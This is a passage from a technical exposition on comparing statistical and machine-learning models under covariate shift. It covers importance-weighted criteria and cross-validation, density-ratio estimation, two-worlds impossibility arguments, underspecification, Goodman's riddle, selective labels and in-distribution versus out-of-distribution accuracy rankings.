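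The derivation follows the one for the trace penalty. Let $s_i$ be the slope of the log score of case $i$ at the value to which the fit converges. Adding case $i$ moves the estimate by about $J_\lambda^{-1}w_i^\lambda s_i/n$, where $J_\lambda$ is the average curvature with weights $w^\lambda$. That raises the case's own weighted log score by about $w_i s_i^T$ times this movement. Summing over the cases gives a penalty of $\mathrm{tr}(J_\lambda^{-1}K_\lambda)$, with

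$$K_\lambda = E_{tr}[w(x)^{1+\lambda}\,s\,s^T].$$

The criterion is therefore

$$IC_\lambda = -2\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\log p(y_i|x_i,\hat\theta_\lambda) + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(J_\lambda^{-1}K_\lambda).$$

If there is no shift, every weight is 1 and the criterion is TIC. For the single-mean model, the penalty is 1.02 without weights, 1.70 with $\lambda = ½$ and 2.81 with full weights, although the model has one parameter in each case. A statistician can compare exponents or models by computing the criterion for each.

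Most criteria in Akaike's tradition assume that each candidate contains the true model. Kawakubo, Sugasawa and Kubokawa (2015), in *Conditional Akaike information under covariate shift with application to small area prediction*, explain why this assumption does more harm under covariate shift. Without a shift, leaving out an important variable lowers the log-likelihood itself, so a penalty derived for correct models does little damage. After a shift, the unweighted log-likelihood no longer estimates performance on the new inputs, and it can miss most of the harm from leaving the variable out. In their simulations, a criterion that assumed every candidate was correct was badly biased for models with missing variables. Their own criterion drops the assumption for individual candidates but still requires the largest model to contain the true one.

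The trace also requires an invertible curvature matrix. Iba and Yano (2021), in *Posterior Covariance Information Criterion for Weighted Inference*, avoid this requirement with a Bayesian criterion that replaces the trace with covariances between log-likelihood terms across random draws from the posterior. All of these covariances can be computed from a single simulation run. They show that the criterion is unbiased in large samples even for singular models, which include many neural networks.

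### Importance-weighted cross-validation

Cross-validation needs an even simpler change. Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, multiply the error on each held-out case by its density ratio:

$$IWCV = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w(x_i)\,\mathrm{loss}(y_i,\hat y_{-i}(x_i)),$$

where $\hat y_{-i}$ is the predictor fitted without case $i$. The loss can be squared error, a count of wrong answers or the negative of the log score.

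They prove that this estimate is almost unbiased, and the proof is short. Hold the other $n-1$ cases fixed, so that the predictor $\hat y_{-i}$ is fixed too, and let $r(x)$ be its expected loss at input $x$. Under covariate shift, $r(x)$ is the same in training and deployment because the output depends on the input in the same way. Averaging over the held-out input gives

$$\int \frac{f_{dep}(x)}{f_{tr}(x)}\,r(x)\,f_{tr}(x)\,dx = \int r(x)\,f_{dep}(x)\,dx,$$

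which is the predictor's expected loss in deployment. Averaging over the other cases then gives the expected deployment loss of a predictor fitted to $n-1$ cases. The only bias comes from fitting to $n-1$ cases instead of $n$, as in ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation.

This argument holds for any type of model and any fitting method, and it does not require a smooth loss. Sugiyama and colleagues could therefore apply it to classification, which earlier corrections did not cover.

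Their main illustration fits a straight line to the wave-shaped function $\mathrm{sinc}(x)$, using 150 training cases with noise of standard deviation ¼. The training inputs are normal with mean 1 and standard deviation ½, and the deployment inputs are normal with mean 2 and standard deviation ¼. Only about 16% of training inputs are above 1.5, compared with 98% of deployment inputs. The curve falls steeply through most of the training range and then turns upwards, so a line that fits the training cases well is far too low in deployment.

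Sugiyama and colleagues fitted the line with exponents from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and chose among them by ordinary or weighted cross-validation with ten blocks. They repeated this 1,000 times.

| How the exponent was chosen | Mean squared error in deployment |
|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-validation | 0.356 |
| Weighted cross-validation | 0.077 |
| Best exponent in hindsight | 0.069 |

No predictor could get an error below about 0.0625, the variance of the noise. The avoidable error was therefore roughly 0.29 with ordinary cross-validation, 0.015 with weighted cross-validation and 0.007 with the best exponent.

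The density ratio in this experiment reaches about 29, and full weighting reduces the 150 cases to an effective sample size of about 10. Weighted selection still worked well, probably because the candidate exponents led to very different errors. If the errors were closer, ten effective cases would often be too few to tell the candidates apart. Sugiyama and colleagues caution, as Yanagihara and colleagues did about TIC, that removing bias doesn't guarantee good selection.

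Weighted selection had a smaller advantage in their classification example, where its error rate was 10.8%, compared with 13.2% for ordinary selection and 9.0% for the best exponent. They also tried 14 data sets from brain-computer interfaces, which infer an intended movement from electrical signals on the scalp. These signals change between the training session and later use. Weighted selection beat ordinary cross-validation on three data sets and tied on the other 11, but its largest advantage was 1.3 percentage points. It beat a classifier without any weights on five data sets and lost to it on one. These results are encouraging but modest, and more than the input distribution may have changed between sessions.

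### Estimating the density ratio

The proof assumes that the density ratio is finite and known. In practice, someone has to estimate it, which requires a sample of deployment inputs but not their outputs. When Sugiyama and colleagues estimated both densities in the sinc experiment, using 100 deployment inputs, the errors rose only slightly. But that experiment has only one input variable. Densities are much harder to estimate with many variables, and dividing one poor estimate by another can increase the error.

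Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues (2008), in *Direct importance estimation for covariate shift adaptation*, estimate the ratio without estimating either density. They write it as a sum of smooth bumps centred on deployment inputs and choose the heights that maximise

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^m \log \hat w(x_j^{dep}),$$

where $m$ is the number of deployment inputs. The heights can't be negative, and the estimated ratios must average 1 over the training inputs. This makes $\hat w f_{tr}$ as close as possible to $f_{dep}$ in KL divergence. With only two types of case, the method simply divides the deployment share of each type by its training share.

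Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues choose the width of the bumps by cross-validating the formula above on the deployment inputs, which are often plentiful because they need no outputs. Importance-weighted cross-validation can't choose the width, because it needs the weights in advance.

Errors in the ratio can change the ranking. Suppose rare cases make up 20% of deployment inputs, so that Model 2 is better, and a statistician estimates that share from a sample of 100. In about 8% of such samples, the estimate is below one in seven, and the weighted comparison ranks Model 1 higher even if the scores within each group are exact.

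### When the model is correct

Weighting also makes estimates less precise when the model is already correct. Suppose both types of case have the same average output, so that the single-mean model is correct. With 1,000 cases, the plain average and the fully weighted average estimate the same number, but the plain average has a variance of 1/1,000 and the weighted average has a variance of 1/360.

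Shimodaira showed that uniform weights are best in large samples if the model is correct. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extended this to finite samples and to every estimator, weighted or not. They proved that ordinary maximum likelihood is *minimax optimal* up to a constant factor, which means no other method can have a much smaller worst-case loss. The result holds for a broad class of smooth models once the sample is large enough, even if the density ratio is unbounded.

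The excess loss in deployment is of the order of

$$\frac{\mathrm{tr}(I_{dep}I_{tr}^{-1})}{n},$$

where $I_{tr}$ and $I_{dep}$ measure how much information about the parameters a case carries under each input distribution. $I_{tr}^{-1}$ determines how precisely the training data pin down the parameters, and $I_{dep}$ determines how much the remaining errors matter in deployment. For a straight line through the origin, doubling the typical size of the inputs makes the trace four times as large. The fitted line then needs four times as much data for the same accuracy, and no reweighting can avoid this.

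Ge and colleagues show that when the model is wrong, ordinary maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong member of the family, while weighted maximum likelihood converges to the right one. The single-mean model is an example when the group averages differ. The case for weighting a wrong model is less complete than the case against weighting a correct one, because their guarantee for the weighted method requires a bounded density ratio and they prove that the method is minimax optimal only for specially constructed examples.

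### Do flexible models make weights unnecessary?

If weights are needed only for wrong models, one could use a model flexible enough to be nearly correct and ignore the weights. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are often close to correct.

Sugiyama, Suzuki and colleagues had already answered a version of this argument. A model that is too flexible has high variance, so someone has to choose how flexible to make it, using cross-validation or a similar score. Under covariate shift, that score is biased unless it is weighted.

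Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues review the later evidence in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023). Several theoretical studies found that flexible methods such as nearest neighbours do well without weights, but these studies assumed that the method could represent the true function. In experiments with deep neural networks, Jonathon Byrd and Zachary Lipton found that weights affected the classifier early in training, but the effect faded once the network had separated the training examples. This is probably because an example the network already fits almost perfectly adds almost nothing to the loss, even if its weight is large.

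Gogolashvili and colleagues then examined flexible models that are still wrong, for example because they can represent only smooth functions and the true function has a jump. They studied kernel ridge regression, which covers models from straight lines to very flexible curves. As data accumulate, its predictor converges to the function in the class that is closest to the true one, measured on the training inputs under ordinary fitting and on the deployment inputs under full weighting. The gap between these two functions shrinks as the class gets better at approximating the truth, which would explain why large networks often seem to do well without weights. They also show that capping the largest weights can make the predictor converge faster than using the exact ratio.

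Most of this debate is about whether to use weights when fitting models. Comparing models that are already fitted is a separate problem, and using flexible models solves it only if their remaining errors are too small to matter. Models 1 and 2 could both be large neural networks trained without weights, and their ranking would still reverse once more than one in seven cases were rare.

### Selecting among thousands of variables

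Searching over many variables makes the problem harder, as it did for the ordinary criteria. For linear regression, Shinpei Imori and Ching-Kang Ing proposed adding one variable at a time, using weighted data, and deciding when to stop with a high-dimensional importance-weighted information criterion (HDIWIC). *High-Dimensional Importance-Weighted Information Criteria* (Cao, Imori and Ing, 2025) proves that this stopping rule works.

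For a model with $k$ of the $p$ available variables, the criterion is

$$HDIWIC = \{1 + s_a(k+1)d_n^2\}\,\hat\sigma_w^2,$$

where $\hat\sigma_w^2$ is the weighted average of the squared errors on the training data and $s_a$ is a constant. The method caps each density ratio at a limit that rises with the sample size, then rescales the weights to average 1. If large ratios are rare enough, $d_n^2$ equals $(\log p)/n$. On the scale of AIC, each variable then costs about $s_a\log p$, so the penalty grows with the number of variables searched, like the one in HGBIC$_p$. If very large ratios are more common, $d_n$ is larger and the criterion stops earlier.

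Cao and colleagues prove that the selected model's prediction error in deployment shrinks at the best rate that their error bound for the method allows. This holds even if the linear model is wrong and the statistician doesn't know how many variables matter. It also holds with estimated density ratios if they are accurate enough. However, it is a large-sample result and requires $s_a$ to be "sufficiently large" without specifying a value. If the full linear model is correct, an unweighted version of the criterion attains a comparable rate as long as the means and covariances of the inputs don't change too much.

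The theory assumes that training and deployment inputs have the same support and that the density ratio is finite everywhere on it. Capping the weights reduces the influence of a few unusual training cases, but if a type of input never occurs in training, there is no case to weight.

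## What training data cannot settle about unseen inputs

No criterion computed from the training data alone, weighted or unweighted, can reliably rank two models on a type of input that never occurs in training, however large the sample. The proof uses two possible worlds that produce the same training data.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose that training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the output is $\sqrt{x}$ plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A statistician who knows the size of the noise fits a straight line and a quadratic. Both are misspecified, and with plenty of data they converge on

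$$\text{line: } 0.8x + 0.267, \qquad \text{quadratic: } -0.571x^2 + 1.371x + 0.171.$$

The line's mean squared error against the true curve is 1/450, and the quadratic's is 1/2450. All the methods covered so far rank the quadratic first. With 1,000 cases, the likelihood-ratio statistic averages about 180, well above the threshold of 3.84, and the quadratic's AIC is lower than the line's by almost the same amount. BIC's approximation gives odds of more than a trillion to one in favor of the quadratic in nearly every sample.

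Both models then predict the output at $x = 4$, where the true value is 2. The line predicts 3.47 and the quadratic predicts −3.49. Both predictions are poor, but the line's is much closer.

In a second world, the output also follows $\sqrt{x}$ up to 1, but beyond that it follows

$$\sqrt{x} - 5\left(\frac{x-1}{3}\right)^3,$$

which equals −3 at $x = 4$.

| | True value at $x = 4$ | Line's error | Quadratic's error |
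|---|---|---|---|
| First world | 2 | 1.47 | 5.49 |
| Second world | −3 | 6.47 | 0.49 |

The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Two fitted models make different predictions somewhere outside the support of the training distribution.
2. There are two possible worlds with the same distribution of training data, and a different model is closer to the truth there in each.
3. The criterion depends only on the training data.
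4. Therefore it ranks the models in the same way in both worlds, and in one of them the ranking is wrong.

A criterion might rank the line first in some samples and the quadratic first in others. Samples have the same distribution in both worlds, so the probability $q$ that it ranks the line first is also the same in both. The criterion is therefore right with probability $q$ in the first world and $1-q$ in the second. One of these is at most ½, so no criterion can beat a coin toss in both worlds. This is true for any sample size, so more data from the same distribution can't help.

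### Where the argument could fail

Two models can be ranked on unseen inputs only if their predictions differ on some of them. The line and the quadratic cross only at $x = 0.21$ and $x = 0.79$, so their predictions differ everywhere outside the training range.

A Bayesian can use a prior to rank the models, but the training data contribute nothing to that ranking. Someone who gives the first world a probability of 99% has good reason to rank the line first. Because any training sample is equally likely in both worlds, the Bayes factor between them is exactly 1, and the probability is still 99% after a million cases.

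The easiest premise to challenge is that both worlds are possible. The second world is always logically possible, but knowledge of the subject may rule it out. If $x$ is the area of a square and the output is the length of its side, the output can't be −3. The midpoint between the models' predictions at $x = 4$ is −0.01, so the line is closer whenever the true value is above that. The statistician can therefore rank the models without knowing the curve, because the meaning of the variables implies that the output can't be negative.

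The line between inputs that never occur in training and inputs that rarely do is also not sharp. If one training input in a million were near 4, the density ratio would be finite and the theory of weighting would apply. But only about one in a thousand samples of 1,000 inputs would contain such a case.

### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Computer scientists call the problem of learning from one distribution in order to predict on another *domain adaptation*. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, used two worlds to show what it requires. Their learner has to classify inputs as 0 or 1. It receives labelled cases from the training distribution and unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution. They examined three assumptions:

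- *Covariate shift*, here without the condition that every deployment input can also occur in training.
- *Similar inputs*: the two input distributions give nearly the same probability to any region on which two classifiers of the chosen type could disagree.
- *A shared good classifier*: some classifier of that type has a low error rate on both distributions.

Successful learning is possible when training and deployment inputs are similar and some classifier does well on both, even if the learner ignores the deployment inputs. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift can't replace either condition. If either is missing, then for any learning algorithm and any sample sizes, there is a task on which the algorithm has at least a 50% chance of returning a classifier that is wrong on at least half of the deployment cases.

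Their simplest example uses numbered points along a line as inputs. Training inputs are the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and deployment inputs are the even-numbered points, all labeled 1. The covariate shift assumption holds trivially, because no input occurs in both distributions. The two sets of inputs are also similar, since any stretch of the line contains about as many odd points as even ones. Yet a classifier trained on the odd points is wrong about nearly all the even ones. The proof adds a second case in which the even points are labeled 0. Whatever classifier the algorithm returns, its deployment error rates in the two cases add up to 1.

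They also warned about weighting, using two examples with the same training distribution and the same deployment inputs. When covariate shift holds, weighting reduces the deployment error from 100% to almost zero, but when the deployment labels are reversed, it raises the error from zero to almost 100%.

A fair objection to the combs is that real labels seldom alternate between close neighbours, but it doesn't apply to the second world above, where the curve bends gently. Ben-David and colleagues also point out that giving each missing tooth a tiny probability would make the supports coincide without changing the result. As in the once-in-a-million case, what matters in practice is whether the sample contains enough cases of the relevant kind.

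In a later paper, *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner show that the total number of cases needed grows without limit as the set of possible inputs grows, even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related. In some settings, however, most of those cases can be unlabelled deployment inputs, which are often much easier to collect than labels.

### Assumptions that restore a ranking

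An added assumption restores the ranking at $x = 4$ if it determines whether the true value is above or below −0.01. Each row of the table combines the training data with one added assumption.

| Added assumption | Possible values at $x = 4$ | Closer model |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Any | Undecided |
| Deployment inputs are known, but not their outputs | Any | Undecided |
| Slope and curvature don't jump at $x = 1$ | Any | Undecided |
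| Beyond 1, the slope stays between −½ and ½ | −0.5 to 2.5 | Undecided |
| Beyond 1, the slope stays between −⅓ and ⅓ | 0 to 2 | Line |
| The output never falls as the input rises | 1 or more | Line |
| The output is a constant times a power of the input | 2 | Line |
| Someone measures the output at $x = 4$ | Close to the measurement | Whichever is closer to it |

Assuming smoothness helps only if the assumption includes a numerical limit. The curve in the second world is smooth in the ordinary sense, with the same slope and curvature at $x = 1$ as the square root. A limit on the slope can settle the ranking, but it has to hold beyond 1, where there are no data to check it. Here, even a limit of ½, the true curve's slope at $x = 1$, is too loose to settle the ranking.

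An invariant mechanism has to mean more than covariate shift, because when training and deployment inputs don't overlap, the covariate shift assumption holds whatever happens at the new inputs. To rank the models on those inputs, we need a reason to think that a particular relationship, such as a power law, continues to hold there.

**A bounded shift** limits how much harm the unseen cases can do. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, presents a standard bound for a classifier $\hat h$ trained on one distribution and used on another:

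$$R_{dep}(\hat h) \le \min_h R_{tr}(h) + \text{estimation error} + E_{tr}|f_{tr}(X) - f_{dep}(X)| + d_{TV},$$

where $R$ is the error rate, $f$ gives the correct labels, and $d_{TV}$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two input distributions assign to any event. If no deployment input can occur in training, $d_{TV}$ is 1, and the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

The bound is more useful when most deployment cases look like training cases. Suppose one classifier is 4 percentage points more accurate than another on the training distribution, and a share $\varepsilon$ of deployment cases is of an unseen kind while the rest follow the training distribution. At worst, the first classifier gets every unseen case wrong and the second gets them all right. The first is still more accurate overall if $0.04(1-\varepsilon) > \varepsilon$, which means $\varepsilon$ is below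 about 3.8%. The log score allows no such guarantee unless it has a lower limit, because a single outcome to which a model gave almost no probability can cancel any lead.

Unlabelled deployment inputs can show that some inputs lie outside the training range and that two models disagree about them, but not which model is right. Some methods try to go further by training a neural network so that deployment inputs look like training inputs in its internal representation. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example where the quantity many of these methods minimise is as low as possible, yet the deployment error is arbitrarily bad. This can happen if the network matches cats in the training data with dogs in the deployment data. *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment* (2019) accepts that no guarantee is possible without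 further assumptions, but argues that well-chosen assumptions can provide one.

**A few labelled deployment cases** are often the best remedy. At $x = 4$ the two predictions are 7 units apart and the noise is 0.1, so a single measurement would settle the ranking there in either world. For two classifiers, only the cases on which they disagree need labels, because the others affect both scores equally. If one classifier is right on 60% of the disagreements, 100 labels will typically put it two standard errors ahead. These labels can also improve the fit. *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains* (Ben-David et al., 2010) derives how much weight to give the errors in each distribution, based on the two sample sizes, the distance between the distributions and the complexity of the classifiers.

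### Correct models and underspecification

A correct model can also fail on unseen inputs if the training data don't determine its parameters. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a simulated epidemic. Infected people pass on the disease at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. The same model generates the data and makes the forecast, so it is correct by construction.

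Early in the epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, and infections grow at a rate of $\beta - 1/D$. Early case counts therefore determine this difference but not the two parameters separately. For example, $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 0.7$ with $D = 2$ both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. But by the standard formula for the peak of such an epidemic, 30% of the population is infectious at once in the first case and 4.5% in the second. D'Amour and colleagues found pairs of parameters that fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart. The pair that the fitting procedure returned depended on its arbitrary starting point. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside information, such as how the virus behaves in patients and how often people meet.

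Information criteria can account for poorly determined parameters, but only by assuming that the model is correct where there are no data. Shimodaira and Maeda (2015), in *An information criterion for model selection with missing data via complete-data divergence*, consider observations with a visible part $y$ and a missing part $z$. The KL divergence for the whole observation splits into two terms:

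$$KL(y \text{ and } z) = KL(y) + KL(z \text{ given } y).$$

The visible data carry information about the first term only. Shimodaira and Maeda's criterion is

$$-2\ell_y(\hat\theta) + P + \mathrm{tr}(I_{yz}I_y^{-1}),$$

where $I_{yz}$ and $I_y$ measure how much information about the parameters the whole observation and its visible part carry. As in AIC, $P$ corrects for the excess fit to old data. The trace replaces AIC's other $P$ and grows when the missing part depends on parameters that the visible part hardly determines. Their proof that the criterion is unbiased in large samples assumes that the model describes $z$ given $y$ correctly. The penalty therefore covers errors in estimating the parameters, but not a model that is wrong about the missing part.

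D'Amour and colleagues call a machine learning procedure *underspecified* if it can return many predictors that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. One of their examples predicts eye pressure from genes. People often inherit neighbouring genetic variants together, so the training data barely distinguish a variant that affects eye pressure from its neighbours, and researchers usually keep one variant from each cluster. In another population the same variants may occur in different combinations. Using mostly British data, D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors from different choices of variants. The predictors performed similarly on held-out British people but varied much more on non-British people. The rank correlation between their scores on the two groups was only 0.135.

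They also trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the network's starting weights, among other things. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Pairs of copies disagreed on an average of 51% of photographs of objects in unusual settings, compared with 25% of ordinary images of the same kinds of object. In another experiment, two networks for detecting eye disease gave almost equally reliable probabilities on images from the four types of camera used in training, but not on images from a fifth.

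These networks date from 2020, and the comparison is severe because copies that are nearly tied on ordinary images differ there mostly by chance. One would expect such small differences to predict little about performance on other images. The low correlations show that predictors with the same score, trained in the same way on the same data, can behave very differently on new kinds of input. They don't show that a *large* lead on the training distribution would disappear after a shift.

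### Simplicity and Goodman's riddle

Philosophers had been discussing for decades the related question of which curve a scientist should draw through a set of points. Infinitely many curves fit the points perfectly. Scientists usually prefer a simple one, but it is hard to say why simplicity should be a guide to truth. In 1994, Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober offered AIC as an answer, because it estimates when a simpler family of curves will predict better. *Simplicity in Model Selection* calls it "quite a revelation" for philosophers that statisticians had already built simplicity into their rules.

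But AIC applies only to new data from the same source, as Forster himself pointed out in 2000. He argued that errors of extrapolation differ from errors in estimating parameters, and that the standard criteria mainly deal with estimation errors. He suggested that simplicity might also help with extrapolation, in which case those criteria would capture only part of Occam's razor.

The square-root example supports this suggestion in only one of its two worlds. The simpler model extrapolates better in the first world, even though the quadratic has a much better AIC, but it extrapolates worse in the second. A general preference for simple models on unseen inputs therefore assumes that worlds like the first are more common, and the training data alone can't support that assumption.

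Nelson Goodman's "new riddle of induction", from the 1940s and 1950s, raises the same difficulty without any statistics. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before a certain future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But they imply different colors, green and blue, for emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

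Counting parameters doesn't solve Goodman's riddle. Suppose one family of curves is the straight lines $a + bx$, and a second is identical up to $x = 1$ but subtracts $5((x-1)/3)^3$ beyond it. Both have two parameters. If all the training data lie at or below $x = 1$, both give the data the same likelihood, so their AICs are equal. Yet at $x = 4$ their predictions differ by 5. In 1997, Scott DeVito used Goodman's riddle to challenge Forster and Sober's solution to the curve-fitting problem.

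Goodman argued that whether a hypothesis is longer, or has to mention a date, depends on the language used to state it. The second formula is longer in our usual notation, and English speakers need a date to define "grue" but not "green". Let *bleen* mean blue if examined before the date and otherwise green, the reverse of grue. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need a date to define "green". Goodman's solution was that some words have a better record in past predictions, and that people are entitled to go on using those words.

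In 2002, Wayne Myrvold and William Harper argued that scientists look for more than the kind of predictive accuracy that AIC estimates. A good theory also lets scientists measure the same quantity from different phenomena, and those measurements agree. Their example was Newton's argument from the orbits of planets and moons to the inverse-square law of gravity.

We can run a similar check on the square-root example. A line fitted to the lower half of the training range has a slope of 1.13, while one fitted to the upper half has a slope of 0.58. The quadratic's coefficient on $x^2$ changes even more, from about −1.6 in the lower half to −0.2 in the upper. A power law has an exponent of ½ in both halves. This is a good reason to distrust both polynomials as descriptions of a mechanism, and some reason to expect the power law to continue. But the second world would pass the same check on the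 training data, so the check can't prove that the power law continues.

### Holding out cases that differ on purpose

In a practical counterpart to Goodman's appeal to past predictions, a statistician can hold out cases that differ from the fitting data in the same way the deployment cases will. Ordinary cross-validation instead splits the data at random, so the held-out cases resemble those used for fitting.

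The psychologists Jerome Busemeyer and Yi-Min Wang proposed such a method, the *generalization criterion*, in 2000. Researchers fit each model to the results of one experimental design, keep the parameters fixed, and compare how well the models predict the results of a design with different conditions. They don't need to penalize models for their number of parameters, because they don't refit the models to the new results. In 2007, the economists Michael Keane and Kenneth Wolpin applied the same idea to a model of how welfare benefits affect young women's decisions about work, marriage and children. They fitted the model to data from several US states and held out Texas, where benefits were much lower.

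In the square-root example, suppose the statistician fits both models to inputs below 0.25 and tests them on the rest of the training range. With plenty of data, the mean squared error on the held-out cases is 0.17 for the line and 1.6 for the quadratic. A random split would have ranked the quadratic first, but this split ranks the line first, and the line is the better model at $x = 4$ in the first world. This split works so well because the square root has the same shape at every scale, so extrapolating from 0.25 to 1 is exactly like extrapolating from 1 to 4.

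However, the held-out inputs must be far enough from the fitting range. If the statistician fits both models to inputs below 0.8 and holds out the rest, the quadratic predicts the held-out data better, because the line becomes the better model only at inputs more than about 37% beyond the end of the fitting range. The statistician would therefore pick the wrong model.

The two-worlds argument still applies, because all the held-out cases come from the training data. The same test also favours the line in the second world, where the line is the wrong choice. But with this method, the statistician has to defend the assumption that one shift resembles another, rather than an assumption about the curve at $x = 4$. An expert may find the resemblance easier to judge.

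A hold-out like Texas also provides evidence about only one shift, however many people it includes. A large sample shows precisely which model predicts better in Texas, but not whether that model would also do so in another state. Several hold-outs, each with a different shift, would better show how far a ranking can be trusted, and researchers have since compared rankings across many shifts.

### Outcomes recorded only for selected cases

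Outcomes can also be missing within the training population. A bank finds out whether applicants repay only if it lends to them, and a hospital may learn whether patients have a disease only if a doctor orders a test. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, study how to evaluate a model before deployment when its data have these *selective labels* and the new population also has a different mix of inputs. Let $D$ be 1 if the outcome is on record and 0 otherwise, let $\pi(x)$ be the probability of a record for a training case with input $x$, and let $L$ be the model's loss. Then

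$$E_{dep}[L] = E_{tr}\left[\frac{f_{dep}(x)}{f_{tr}(x)}\cdot\frac{D}{\pi(x)}\cdot L\right].$$

The density ratio corrects for the new mix of inputs, and $1/\pi(x)$ corrects for the missing outcomes.

Suppose half of a bank's applicants have long credit histories and half have short ones. The bank lends to 80% of those with long histories and 10% of those with short ones. A second bank, where 60% of applicants have short histories, wants to choose between two models.

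| | Loss, long history | Loss, short history | Average over recorded outcomes | Average at the second bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.122 | 0.220 |
| Model 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.129 | 0.168 |

Model 1 has the lower average loss on the recorded outcomes, but Model 2 would do better at the second bank. The formula gives each recorded applicant with a long history a weight of $(0.4/0.5)/0.8 = 1$, and each with a short history a weight of $(0.6/0.5)/0.1 = 12$. The weighted averages match the last column. Correcting only for the different mix of applicants would give weights of 0.8 and 1.2, and Model 1 would still have a slightly lower average loss per recorded case.

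In practice, the weights have to be estimated. Ulichney and Coston combine the estimated weights with a second model that predicts the loss from the inputs, which makes the result less sensitive to errors in either the weights or the model. They report that, in tests on intensive care records, their estimate followed the true deployment loss more closely than methods that corrected for only one of the two problems.

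Their result relies on four assumptions. The density ratio must be bounded, and every kind of training case must have some chance of a recorded outcome. The difference between the two populations must be a covariate shift. Among training cases with the same inputs, whether the outcome is recorded must be independent of the outcome itself. Ulichney and Coston note that neither of the last two assumptions can be tested directly with the data.

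The last assumption can fail if loan officers approve applicants with short histories only when they make a good impression in person, and nobody records the impression. The rejected applicants might have repaid as often as the approved ones, or they might mostly have defaulted. The bank's records would be the same either way, but which model is better could depend on which is true. If the bank never lends to people with short histories, $\pi(x)$ is zero for them, and the bank has no outcomes to weight. It could get some by lending to a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject.

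## Whether in-distribution scores rank predictors after a shift

The two-worlds argument shows that training data can't guarantee a ranking on unseen inputs, but not how often rankings hold in practice. Researchers can measure this by scoring many trained models on labelled test data from the training distribution (*in-distribution*) and from a different one (*out-of-distribution*), then comparing the two rankings. For image classifiers of widely varying quality, the rankings often agree almost perfectly. On some medical images and protein tasks, the in-distribution ranking is a poor predictor of the out-of-distribution ranking, and noisy training labels can reverse the order.

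### Accuracy on the line

Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger pictures in a thousand), following the original procedures closely. Neural networks were less accurate on the new pictures, but plotting their new accuracies against their old ones gave an almost exactly straight line. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues tested how far this pattern extends. They trained more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression and nearest neighbours to large neural networks, and scored each on data like its training data and on shifted data.

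They plotted accuracies on a *probit* scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ by $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2. The scale stretches the region near 100%, and the points lie closer to a straight line than they do on a percentage scale. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy that the line accounts for.

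| Trained on | Tested on | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New pictures, similar procedure (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures from another source (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Pictures with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New pictures, similar procedure | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
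| Wildlife cameras, after training on ImageNet | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras only | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, its training time or the amount of training data moved it along the line but rarely off it.

Even with an $R^2$ of 0.99, about 3% of randomly chosen pairs of models swap places after the shift, if the points scatter normally around the line. If we keep only models whose in-distribution accuracies vary a tenth as much on the probit scale, the scatter stays the same, so $R^2$ falls to about 0.5 and 25% of pairs swap. This helps explain the low rank correlation that D'Amour and colleagues found among predictors with similar scores.

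Miller and colleagues also found shifts where in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy did not follow a clear line. In Camelyon17, a data set of tissue images that may include a tumour, the test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

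Training first on another data set can also change the line. On the wildlife pictures, networks that had already learned from ImageNet followed a different line from networks trained on wildlife alone, but on the satellite images both kinds followed the same line. A ranking may therefore be less reliable when it mixes models with different training histories.

### Why the points might fall on a line

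Miller and colleagues give a simple model in which such a line appears. It has two equally common classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. An input has $d$ coordinates and equals $y\mu$ plus normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\theta\cdot x$, where we can take $\theta$ to have length 1. Its accuracy is $\Phi(\theta\cdot\mu/\sigma)$.

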